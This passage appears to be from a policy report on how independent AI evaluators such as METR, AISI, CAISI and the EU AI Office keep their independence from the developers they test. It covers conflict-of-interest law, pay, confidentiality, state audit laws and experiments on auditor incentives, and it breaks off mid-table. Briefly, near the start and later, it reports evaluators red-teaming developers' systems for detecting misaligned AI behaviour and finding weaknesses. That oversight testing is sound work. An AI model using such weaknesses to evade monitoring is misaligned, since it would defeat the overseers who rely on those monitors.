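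Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI did not prevent METR from publishing this, which is some evidence that it has not pulled back, although the work may have taken place before the dismissals.

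OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to keep its promise on embedded evaluators. It had not presented a plan when Tom's Hardware reported on METR's move into Anthropic in October, and there appears to have been no public announcement of an embedded team by early December. OpenAI does have a general commitment to outside evaluators, a stated policy on redactions, and a record of temporary investigations by METR and Redwood.

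### Money and access

METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations. It relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised around US$71 million in commitments in six months. Its funders include individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as AISI. A government tester therefore helps fund an independent evaluator, which is another link between groups that are supposed to check each other's conclusions.

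Developers give METR access to their models, along with free tokens, the units in which they measure and bill use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Donors could pay for tokens if a company stopped providing them, but they cannot buy access to an unreleased model. METR's income therefore protects it much better against financial pressure than against the loss of access.

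METR acknowledged this pressure in its Frontier Risk Report, admitting that the need for good working relations with the companies had affected some of its judgement calls. It also stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can allow for disclosed redactions much more easily than for criticisms that METR chose to soften or leave out.

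### METR's criticism of its host

METR's strongest recent criticism of Anthropic came from a separate investigation, conducted from 12 August to 29 October, into how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the investigation had begun well before the embedding and was separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

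METR had weaker rights over this investigation than its embedded team has:

| | Investigation of AI acceleration | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Announced on 15 October 2026, with no end date |
| Access | Selected internal data and staff interviews | Similar to internal risk staff's, with exceptions |
| What Anthropic can redact | Any non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance |
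| How METR can respond | Disclose whether the redactions affected important evidence | Challenge the redactions publicly |

METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. This acknowledgement appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

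The investigation shows that access can change an evaluator's mind considerably. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and was surprised by their surprise. Results from public models alone were consistent with progress continuing at its old rate, apart from one jump. Scores for unreleased models made that view much harder to defend.

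METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at twice the previous rate is weaker evidence of independence. Although the finding was alarming, Anthropic may not have found it especially unwelcome. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and the faster improvement would have pleased some investors. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

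METR's other publication that day is a better test. In it, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report and said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR also said publicly that the company appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic acknowledged five days later that it had met the threshold, and pressure from METR may have contributed. But McCandlish had already promised an account of where the company stood against its policy, so Anthropic might have reached the same decision anyway.

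These criticisms and the May review count against the simplest version of cultural capture, in which an evaluator with close ties to a company stops contradicting it. METR contradicted Anthropic on an important safety claim while six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices. But the separation rules mean the critics were probably not among those six, so METR's continued willingness as an organisation to criticise Anthropic doesn't show how the six would behave.

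Evaluators can also make the same mistakes as the company while remaining candid. METR's estimate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9 was based on Anthropic's own version of a public index of model capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If that index exaggerates recent progress, METR and Anthropic will both have overestimated it. METR also reported informal polls and interviews in which employees using the strongest internal model judged themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, although it had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey and its earlier research had found such self-assessments hard to calibrate. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about the evidence, which is some sign that they were not just adopting the company's interpretation.

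### The first weeks of a single arrangement

METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report presented as the work of the embedded team, so the rights to publish without a veto and to challenge a redaction have no public track record yet. By 5 December, seven weeks had passed since Anthropic announced the arrangement, which is too short a time to rule out cultural capture.

Anthropic gave its best terms to an organisation it had worked with for years, and kept the right to approve reports from newcomers. Embedding has so far relied on trust from an existing relationship and has not created a professional standing that other evaluators could earn.

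Nobody has published evidence on changes in working habits. Anthropic's staff might start recording doubts more carefully because METR will read them, or METR's evaluators might start to see Anthropic's internal measures as the natural way to describe risk. To tell which had happened, researchers would need to compare both groups' work from before October 2026 with their work a year or so later. They would also need examples from a developer without an embedded team, because methods are changing quickly across the field.

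Anthropic volunteered for this scrutiny and chose METR, which knew it well, so even a good result would be little evidence that the arrangement would work with a reluctant developer or an inexperienced evaluator. A second team with no previous ties to Anthropic could help measure how closeness to the company affects evaluators' judgment. It would accept the same confidentiality rules and assess the same internal evidence as the embedded team before seeing that team's conclusions. If the second team were consistently harsher, the embedded evaluators might have become too lenient, or they might understand the company's systems better. Planting faults in the evidence beforehand would help distinguish between these explanations.

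## How mandates, secrecy, pay and conflict rules limit exchange

METR and Anthropic could set the terms of METR's placement themselves because neither is a public body. Government testers have less freedom. AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office have different legal powers, and each must apply conflict-of-interest rules that predate AI testing, so an exchange that raises few problems at one may be unlawful at another.

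### One secondment, three government bodies

Suppose OpenAI lends an engineer to a government tester for six months, keeps paying the engineer's salary and holds the job open.

At AISI, the engineer would join a research organisation inside a British ministry. AISI studies models and advises ministers but can't penalise a company, so the engineer couldn't spare OpenAI a fine or help impose one on a rival. The difficulty would be trust, because Anthropic and Google give AISI unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if a competitor's employee worked on the same team. AISI could have the engineer work only on shared software such as Inspect, but then the engineer would learn little about how a government judges a model. AISI seems to take people on loan, since its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says benefits may differ for secondees.

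CAISI works more closely with industry. In June 2025 the commerce secretary told it to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help companies write voluntary standards, according to NIST. It is also the companies' main contact in the American government for testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often give it models with reduced or no safeguards, so the OpenAI engineer might see a rival's model in that state. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, for which the engineer would need a security clearance. The United States normally grants clearances only to its citizens.

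CAISI's staff may also be unable to keep a professional promise to publish. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. A tester who thought the public should see an unwelcome result would have to persuade those superiors, stay silent or resign.

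The EU AI Office is the hardest case because it helps to enforce a law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able, under the AI Act, to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order a company to withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The engineer's explanations of OpenAI's methods could become evidence against the company, and OpenAI would benefit from knowing what the engineer learned about an investigation. The Commission can instead appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This would let METR's staff contribute without joining the office, but it would not give the office up-to-date knowledge from inside a developer.

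### American conflict law

A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars executive-branch employees from working on a particular matter that would affect their financial interests. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer count as the employee's own, as do those of any organisation with which the employee is negotiating or has arranged a job. An evaluation of one company's model would probably be a particular matter. The OpenAI engineer therefore could not test OpenAI's models, and might have to avoid rivals' models too if the results would directly and predictably affect OpenAI's business. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

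The same section requires a CAISI tester who starts negotiating for a job at Anthropic to stop working on matters that affect the company (recusal). A large agency can easily assign someone else, but CAISI is so small that it may have only one specialist in a subject such as biological weapons, and would then have to delay the test or run a weaker one.

Section 207 limits what officials can do after they leave government, but it does not forbid them from taking a job with a company they oversaw, so Elizabeth Kelly could move from the American institute to Anthropic. Former officials may never represent a new employer before the federal government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial personal part. The ban lasts two years for matters they were responsible for in their final year but took no such part in. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on contacting their former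 department to seek official action. But a former CAISI tester could join OpenAI and advise colleagues on dealing with CAISI, provided the tester kept CAISI's secrets. Section 207 therefore does little to stop testers from being lenient in the hope of a job.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies exchange staff with outside organisations for up to two years, extendable by two more. State and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some non-profits qualify, but commercial developers do not. To qualify, METR would have to show that advising or doing research for governments or universities was one of its principal functions. The Act also does not cover foreign governments, so the "expert talent transfers" in the 2024 agreement between AISI and its American counterpart would have needed another legal basis.

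A company could try to avoid these limits by letting CAISI hire its engineer, but Section 209 generally forbids the company from making up the difference in salary. It exempts people appointed to work no more than 130 days in a year, so a four-month placement may be possible where a year-long one is not. Section 208 would still limit which models the engineer could test.

These statutes bind federal employees but not the staff of partner companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI (now CAISSI) and used to evaluate roughly 30 leading models. Meta, which owns part of Scale, also develops such models. Section 208 would probably bar a Meta engineer on loan to CAISI from much of this work, but it did not apply to Scale's employees. An agency can therefore find it easier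 to share a project with a company than to borrow one of its engineers, even when the conflict of interest is just as serious.

### Shares that have not vested

Developers often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. In an invented example, an engineer has shares worth US$1.6 million that vest evenly over four years. If the shares keep vesting while the engineer spends a year at CAISI, the engineer keeps a financial interest in the developer. If the developer suspends vesting for that year, the engineer gives up or postpones US$400,000 of pay.

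The usual remedies work poorly here. Federal employees who must sell shares to take up a post can postpone the tax on their gains, but they cannot sell unvested shares. American ethics rules also exempt small holdings in publicly traded companies, though most engineers with several years at a developer would own too much to qualify. An agency may waive section 208 in writing if it finds that an interest is not substantial enough to affect an employee's integrity, but it could hardly reach that finding for an interest of US$400,000.

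Independent evaluators who used to work for developers have the same problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that they often can't sell their shares for some time. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule barring evaluators from assessing a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. The rule is simple to apply, but it would exclude many people with recent experience inside a developer. A developer could instead buy back a former employee's vested shares at a price set by an outsider. This would remove the financial interest, although the public might suspect that a generous price was a reward.

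Shares can also discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, under threat of losing vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former researcher who later criticised developers' power over evaluators, had refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. A profession could forbid its members to sign such promises, but someone would then have to compensate those who lost money by obeying.

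### Leaving a British or European post

Britain's Business Appointment Rules apply to civil servants who want to take outside work after they leave. The rules cover senior staff for two years after leaving and usually cover everyone else for one. Junior staff need permission only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer or have seen its competitors' commercially sensitive information. Many AISI testers would meet the second condition, because they examine unreleased models from several competing developers.

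When a civil servant leaves, the department can impose a waiting period, forbid lobbying or keep the person away from certain subjects. These rules are part of the terms of employment, not criminal law, and a department has few ways to punish someone who has left. European Commission staff must give notice of any job they take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests, the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions.

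A waiting period must be long enough for what the tester knows to go out of date. In AI that may take only months, because developers release new models often. Even six months without pay would deter many people from joining AISI, and paying testers to wait would use money that could hire their replacements.

### What a METR tester could take to another organisation

METR's confidentiality policy, as of February 2026, shows how secrecy would limit a rotation even between two bodies that want to cooperate. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows who the developer is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes, and they work on a private copy of METR's code.

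If one of these researchers went to AISI for six months, they could probably bring much of METR's methods and software, since METR makes these widely available to its staff and eventually publishes much of the work. But they could not tell AISI what the model can do, when METR is testing it or who made it.

METR warns its staff that confirming they do not have access to a model helps others work out which models they can access. Recusal could also reveal this, because if the researcher left meetings at AISI only when Google's next model came up, colleagues might guess that METR was testing it. Staying out of all discussions of unreleased models would avoid this, but the researcher would then miss much of AISI's most important work. It would be better for developers to agree in advance that METR and AISI may share results, though each developer would have to consent and would lose some control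 over who knew about its models.

METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on developers. They can point out that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, but should not make sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to a given level of ability. A METR researcher teaching a joint course would therefore have to leave out many of the most instructive cases. METR's methods of teaching confidentiality would suit such a course well, though. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR logs slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong.

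Government testers face stricter rules. American officials who reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime and lose their jobs. American law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. This protection would cover an OpenAI employee who reported a suspected breach to CAISI, but not one who reported it to METR. A professional code cannot grant this immunity, so a legislature would have to extend it to disclosures made to evaluators.

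Security vetting can rule out a short rotation. According to AISI, people usually need at least two years of recent residence in Britain for its ordinary clearances and ten years for the highest. Some posts don't require vetting, and AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work. But a METR researcher who came from California for six months would probably be limited to less sensitive projects.

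### Noncompete terms and competition law

A developer may also try to stop its staff from joining a rival. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had put some British staff under noncompete terms of up to a year and paid them during that time. California generally does not enforce noncompete terms, so testers there can change employers more freely. A contract could exempt moves to AISI or a non-profit evaluator with little harm to the developer, since neither sells a competing model. The developer would still need assurance that the person would not move on from AISI to a competitor.

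Developers can also use contracts to restrict evaluators' work for rival developers. An evaluator could respond by assigning a separate team to each client. Apollo Research has an estimated 15 to 20 staff. If it served Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI this way, each team would have four or five people, and nobody would be free to compare the companies.

Competition law applies to employers that compete for workers, even if they do not sell the same product. METR and OpenAI, for example, want to hire the same kind of researcher. If the members of an exchange scheme promised not to recruit one another's staff, the American government might treat the promise as an illegal agreement and, in some cases, a crime. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid US$415 million in 2015 to settle employees' claims over such promises. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero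 and Glovo €329 million for conduct that included agreeing not to hire each other's staff.

Members of an exchange scheme could lawfully accept a narrower restriction if the exchange needed it, such as a promise not to recruit a secondee until the placement ends. In a common career track, organisations can recognise the same credential, but competing employers would risk fixing wages if they agreed what each grade should earn.

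Developers can usually share methods for detecting faults more safely than release dates, prices or plans. A neutral body can help by setting the agenda and keeping commercial information out of the discussion. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent non-profit should administer shared funding for assessments, partly to address antitrust concerns. A California state agency will convene working groups on AI verification standards, and the groups must include engineers from competing companies. Lawyers would still need to review these arrangements, which could be expensive for a small evaluator.

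### Pay

In 2025, AISI advertised technical jobs with total packages of about £65,000 to £145,000 a year (the latter worth about US$190,000 at that year's exchange rates). Most federal salaries in the United States stopped at around US$195,000. Anthropic commonly advertised US$315,000 to US$560,000 for research engineers, excluding shares, which was roughly 1.6 to 3 times the pay of the best-paid testers at either government body. Developers have probably raised their pay since. METR can compete with developers on salary, but as a non-profit it cannot offer shares that might make its employees rich.

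AISI closes part of the gap by paying a "technical talent allowance" on top of a civil service base salary. The allowance counts as ordinary pay, but AISI contributes 28.97% of only the base salary to the pension. In one of the £145,000 packages from 2025, the base salary was £68,770, so AISI would contribute about £20,000 a year, compared with £42,000 if it used the full package.

Low government pay makes some kinds of exchange more likely than others. A developer's engineer might accept a pay cut for six months out of public spirit, but an AISI tester who had spent a year on a developer's salary might not want to return to the institute. The developer could keep paying its engineer during the secondment, as in the OpenAI example, but the engineer would then depend on the developer for income while working for a body that tests the developer's models.

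A government could match developers' salaries for a few specialists, though CAISI could not afford many. Twenty people at US$400,000 each would cost US$8 million of its US$10 million budget. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to insulate the body that designates and oversees evaluators from government salary caps. That would help it recruit but give legislators less control over its spending.

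### What the new audit laws require

Three American state laws passed in 2026 set rules for people and organisations that audit AI. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the only one that requires developers to hire an auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) dates its signing to 6 July. California's two laws received final approval on 9 September, and their texts appear on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

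| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Annual audits of large developers, from 2028 | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law, from 2029 | Organisations that seek state designation, under criteria due by January 2028 |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence | No operational or management dependence on the company |
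| Payment by the company | Allowed, but not tied to results | Reasonable pay allowed | Market rates allowed, but not tied to results |
| Job moves | No waiting period | No job talks during an audit; 12-month limit on some former employees | No specific waiting period |
| Competence | Experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models | The team must have the necessary skills between them | Staff with enough technical expertise |

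California's legislature weakened AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit before it passed the bill. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final text bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they take part in the audit, but they can start job talks the day after it ends.

The legislature also narrowed the rule for people who leave a developer to become auditors. They must now wait 12 months only if the audit covers matters for which they had material responsibility. A former Anthropic engineer who had built its monitoring system could not audit that system within a year of leaving, but could audit an unrelated part of the company. This seems a reasonable compromise for a small field, because the engineer's expertise remains available and nobody has to judge their own work.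 Auditors who break the rules can lose their place on the state register, which they need to sell these audits.

Illinois takes a lighter approach to individuals. The Act bars the developer and the audit firm from having a financial interest in each other, but for the firm's staff it requires only that the audit report name them and disclose any conflicts of interest. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's commitment to fund safeguards alongside Anthropic would disqualify its subsidiary Faculty from auditing Anthropic.

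METR could face a similar question in California, where the state must consider whether an organisation depends operationally on the company it assesses before designating it under SB 813. METR relies on developers for access to unreleased models. Counting this as dependence would exclude nearly every evaluator with experience of the most advanced models, but if California did not count it, a designated evaluator could still lose access after a harsh report. SB 813 is voluntary, so METR does not need designation for its present work. Its voluntary tests probably also fall outside AB 1405, which covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

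Under AB 1405, licensed accountants and their firms satisfy the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards draw on long experience with financial conflicts but not with AI models. California has thus given an established profession an advantage before AI testers have written their own professional code, much as Abbott's theory of competing professions would predict.

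None of these laws makes evaluators fully independent of the companies that pay them and that they assess. Illinois auditors will have a legal right to the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, although the developer may make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. But the developer chooses its auditor every year, and may prefer one that was lenient the last time.

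A pooled fund would remove that choice. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or an estimated US$10 million to US$50 million a year each. The fund would select and pay the assessors, who would move to a different company after a set period. Even the smallest contribution would equal CAISI's annual budget.

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make such payments compulsory, because companies can stop supporting a voluntary fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Developers would bear most of the cost, but evaluators could no longer choose their clients. Kalkar and colleagues also recommend barring evaluators from selling a company advice on fixing the faults they had found, though a small evaluator might need that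 income to survive between assessments.

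## Experiments on joint training, group identity and auditor incentives

Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund would stop AI companies from choosing and paying their own assessors. Economists have tested a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Other researchers have run experiments on joint training, contact between social groups and professional identity. None of these experiments involved AI evaluators, but most assigned people or workplaces at random, so they can show whether an arrangement changed behaviour or just attracted people who already behaved differently.

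### Auditors the factory did not choose

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Private firms do much of this work, and each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. This system already had much of what reformers want for AI auditing. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly US$480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

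Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to randomly assign 233 plants to a new audit system for two years, while another 240 stayed under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor by lottery, and a central pool paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

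The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for particulates, such as soot, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

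In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were less likely to report that a plant complied when working under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on more honest firms joining the scheme. The firms applied their professional standards differently depending on who chose them, paid them and checked their work.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. They thought the parts depended on one another. With a fixed fee but no lottery, for example, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor, and with higher pay but no checks, auditors could take the money and carry on as before. The evidence on the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, although something else might have changed at the same time.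 Under the old system, auditors also became more accurate after engineers had rechecked one of their plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of the auditors' particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledged that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

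### Judging a client fairly

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their reports were false. AI evaluators may be more likely to make honest errors, interpreting ambiguous evidence in a developer's favour. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested for this kind of error in 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of the auditors, chosen at random, that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the rest that they were working for an outside investor.

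Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. That is less than half an extra approval per person over five cases, but the auditors gained nothing by favouring an imaginary client. They were probably also more suspicious than usual, because all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias. On the other hand, nobody risked a lawsuit for approving bad accounts.

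Moore and colleagues followed this with two laboratory experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, and each had an agent to advise on its value. The agents then gave the researchers a private valuation, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate, which was US$14 million. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents valued the company at an average of US$17.6 million and buyers' agents at US$9.8 million. In the second, the averages were US$16.5 million and US$11.3 million.

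The agents knew they were biased but underestimated by how much. In the later experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about US$0.6 million, but those valuations were US$2.6 million below the experts'. A professional code requiring impartiality would not help evaluators much with a bias they cannot measure in themselves. Moore and colleagues concluded that removing partisan ties might be the only way to remove the conflict.

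One experiment also varied how the agents were paid: some received a flat fee, some shared in the client's gains, and some could hope for future business. The other varied how well the agents knew their clients: some never met their client, some sat beside the client, and some chatted about hobbies and home towns first. None of this significantly changed the bias in private valuations. That is only weak evidence against Kwak's view that closer contact makes overseers more lenient, because each experiment had just 56 agents spread over six conditions, or about nine in each, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of conversation is also much less contact than six months in the same office. Agents who never met their clients were less biased, by about US$2.1 million, which fits Kwak's view but could have been chance.

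The hope of future business affected what agents told their clients. Only 17% of agents with this hope endorsed the client's own valuation without changes, compared with about half of the others. Two thirds of the revisions suggested by the first group went further in the client's favour, so their lower endorsement rate was not a sign of independence.

All these agents had advised one side before anyone asked them to be neutral. METR's embedded evaluators start as checkers, so the results apply less directly to them than to a METR researcher who spends a rotation helping Anthropic write a risk report. That researcher should not review the report afterwards, even if no money is at stake.

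### Bankers reminded of their job

Shared professional norms could make people less honest if the norms are bad. The economists Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal tested this in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), with 128 employees of a large international bank. They randomly assigned 61 to answer questions about their work, such as how long they had been in banking, and the other 67 to answer questions about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and was paid about US$20 for each win they reported. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses.

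The bankers who had been thinking about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had been thinking about work reported winning 58.2%. If half of their tosses were actually losses, they misreported about 16% of those losses as wins (8.2 divided by 50). The gap between the groups is about two thirds of a toss per person, worth around US$13.

Cohn and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with 133 employees in other industries, who were no less honest after thinking about their jobs. Collins points out in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* that they reported 3 percentage points fewer wins than their own comparison group. The University of Zurich, where the bank study's researchers worked, cautioned against concluding that bankers are generally dishonest or that the whole industry has a bad culture. Stöckl (2015) questioned in *Dishonest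 or professional behavior?* whether the bankers had been dishonest, arguing that features of the experiment might have led them to act as their profession required.

*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. It found no significant difference between bankers who had thought about work and those who had thought about leisure. In the Asia Pacific sample, both groups reported more wins than a fair coin would produce, so some bankers in each group cheated.

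The Asia Pacific result is more informative than the Middle East one because the questions did get people thinking about work. Bankers who were asked about work then completed more word puzzles with banking terms than their colleagues did. The same check failed in the Middle East, where only two of the 71 bankers asked about work completed "_ _ock" as "stock", while 47 wrote "clock". The questions may have had little effect there, or the puzzles may have been a poor test for people at a commercial bank.

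Neither sample settles whether the original result was a fluke. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Many institutions worried about unfavourable findings, and Rahwan and colleagues expected that only banks with a sound culture had agreed. Cohn and colleagues raised much the same objection and added that the bank they had studied did trading and investment, while one of the later ones was a commercial bank. Experiments inside AI developers would have the same problem, because the companies with the most to hide could refuse.

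Scientists' behaviour varies in a similar way. Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss (2024) studied how thinking about their profession affected scientists' truth-telling. An effect from their first experiment reappeared among North American scientists in a second, but reversed among scientists from Southern Europe and East Asia. Strengthening AI testers' professional identity therefore might not make them more honest. The effect would probably depend on what they already associated with the job, such as publishing bad news or helping a company release its model on time.

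### Teammates and opponents

Gaertner and Dovidio's theory predicts that people who come to see themselves as one group will treat each other better. In *Types of Contact* (2021), the economist Matt Lowe tested how the type of contact matters among 1,261 young men from different castes in northern India. He randomly assigned some to month-long cricket leagues and the rest to a comparison group. Some players joined single-caste teams and others joined mixed ones. The caste of their opponents also varied at random, so Lowe could compare the effects of having teammates and opponents from other castes.

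According to a summary of Lowe's cricket study in VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, having teammates from other castes increased cross-caste friendships and made trade between castes more efficient, while facing them as opponents reduced both. An earlier draft of the study reported that having such teammates also cut players' favouritism towards their own caste by 33% when they voted on who should receive cricket rewards.

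AI testers have both collaborative and adversarial contact with developers, since AISI runs joint projects with them and also attacks their monitoring systems. The cricket results suggest that joint projects would improve cooperation more than adversarial testing would. They do not show which is better for oversight, because Lowe measured friendship, trade and favouritism, not whether players would report a teammate's cheating to the umpire.

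Adversarial testing also differs from a cricket match because a developer that wants a reliable monitoring system benefits when METR breaks it. Lowe told the American Economic Association that contact becomes more collaborative when people share goals and succeed or fail together. A joint exercise could create these conditions by pairing testers from Anthropic with testers from AISI and having the pairs compete to find faults in a model neither organisation built, such as Kimi K3. The testers would practise attacking a model together without having to criticise a partner's product.

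A later experiment in India, by Anujit Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), compared meeting many people from another group with spending sustained time with one of them. Meeting many people corrected false beliefs about the group, while sustained contact with one person built social and economic ties. Neither effect extended fully to the rest of the group. A course with students from a dozen organisations resembles meeting many people, and a long rotation at one developer is closer to sustained contact. If AI testers respond similarly, the course would clear up misunderstandings with less risk of creating strong attachments. After a rotation at Google DeepMind, a tester might trust former colleagues there but still have little idea what to expect from OpenAI.

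### Doctors and nurses in the same class

The most direct experiments on joint training come from health care, where members of different professions sometimes take courses together to improve their teamwork. *Interprofessional education* (Reeves, Perrier and colleagues, 2013), a systematic review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, included only 15 studies that met its criteria, eight of them randomised trials. Seven studies reported better professional practice or patient outcomes, four had mixed results and four found no effect. The improvements included fewer clinical errors by emergency department teams, better teamwork in operating rooms and better handling of domestic violence cases.

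The 15 studies were often small and differed so much in what they taught and measured that Reeves and colleagues would not generalise about whether joint training works or which parts of it matter. The seven successes therefore do not show that it works about half the time. SUPPORT Summaries (2017) judged the review well conducted but noted that its search for studies ended in August 2011. A related Cochrane review, *Interprofessional collaboration to improve professional practice and healthcare outcomes* (Reeves, Pelone and colleagues, 2017), covered workplace measures, such as joint ward rounds and checklists, rather than courses. It included nine trials and found the evidence too uncertain for clear conclusions.

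Few studies qualified for the 2013 review, partly because it required evidence about patients or the care they received. It would have excluded a study that only asked students whether they now respected other professions more. Attitudes are easier to change and measure than patient outcomes. A nurse can leave a one-day course with a higher opinion of doctors and say so on a form, perhaps knowing what the organisers hope to hear. Patients' recovery also depends on staffing, equipment and how ill they were to begin with, and the nurse may return to a ward where nobody else took the course. Similarly, evaluators and developers could get on better after a joint course but still miss the same faults.

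All 15 studies compared joint training with no training. None compared it with teaching the same material to each profession separately, so where errors fell, the reason may have been the lessons rather than the mixed class. This matters for AI because, if METR's and Anthropic's testers learned just as much in separate classes, they could get the benefit of common methods without forming friendships that might make criticism harder.

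### Identity compared with incentives

The experiments differ in how directly they measured honesty and in what they changed:

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Main result | Measure of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
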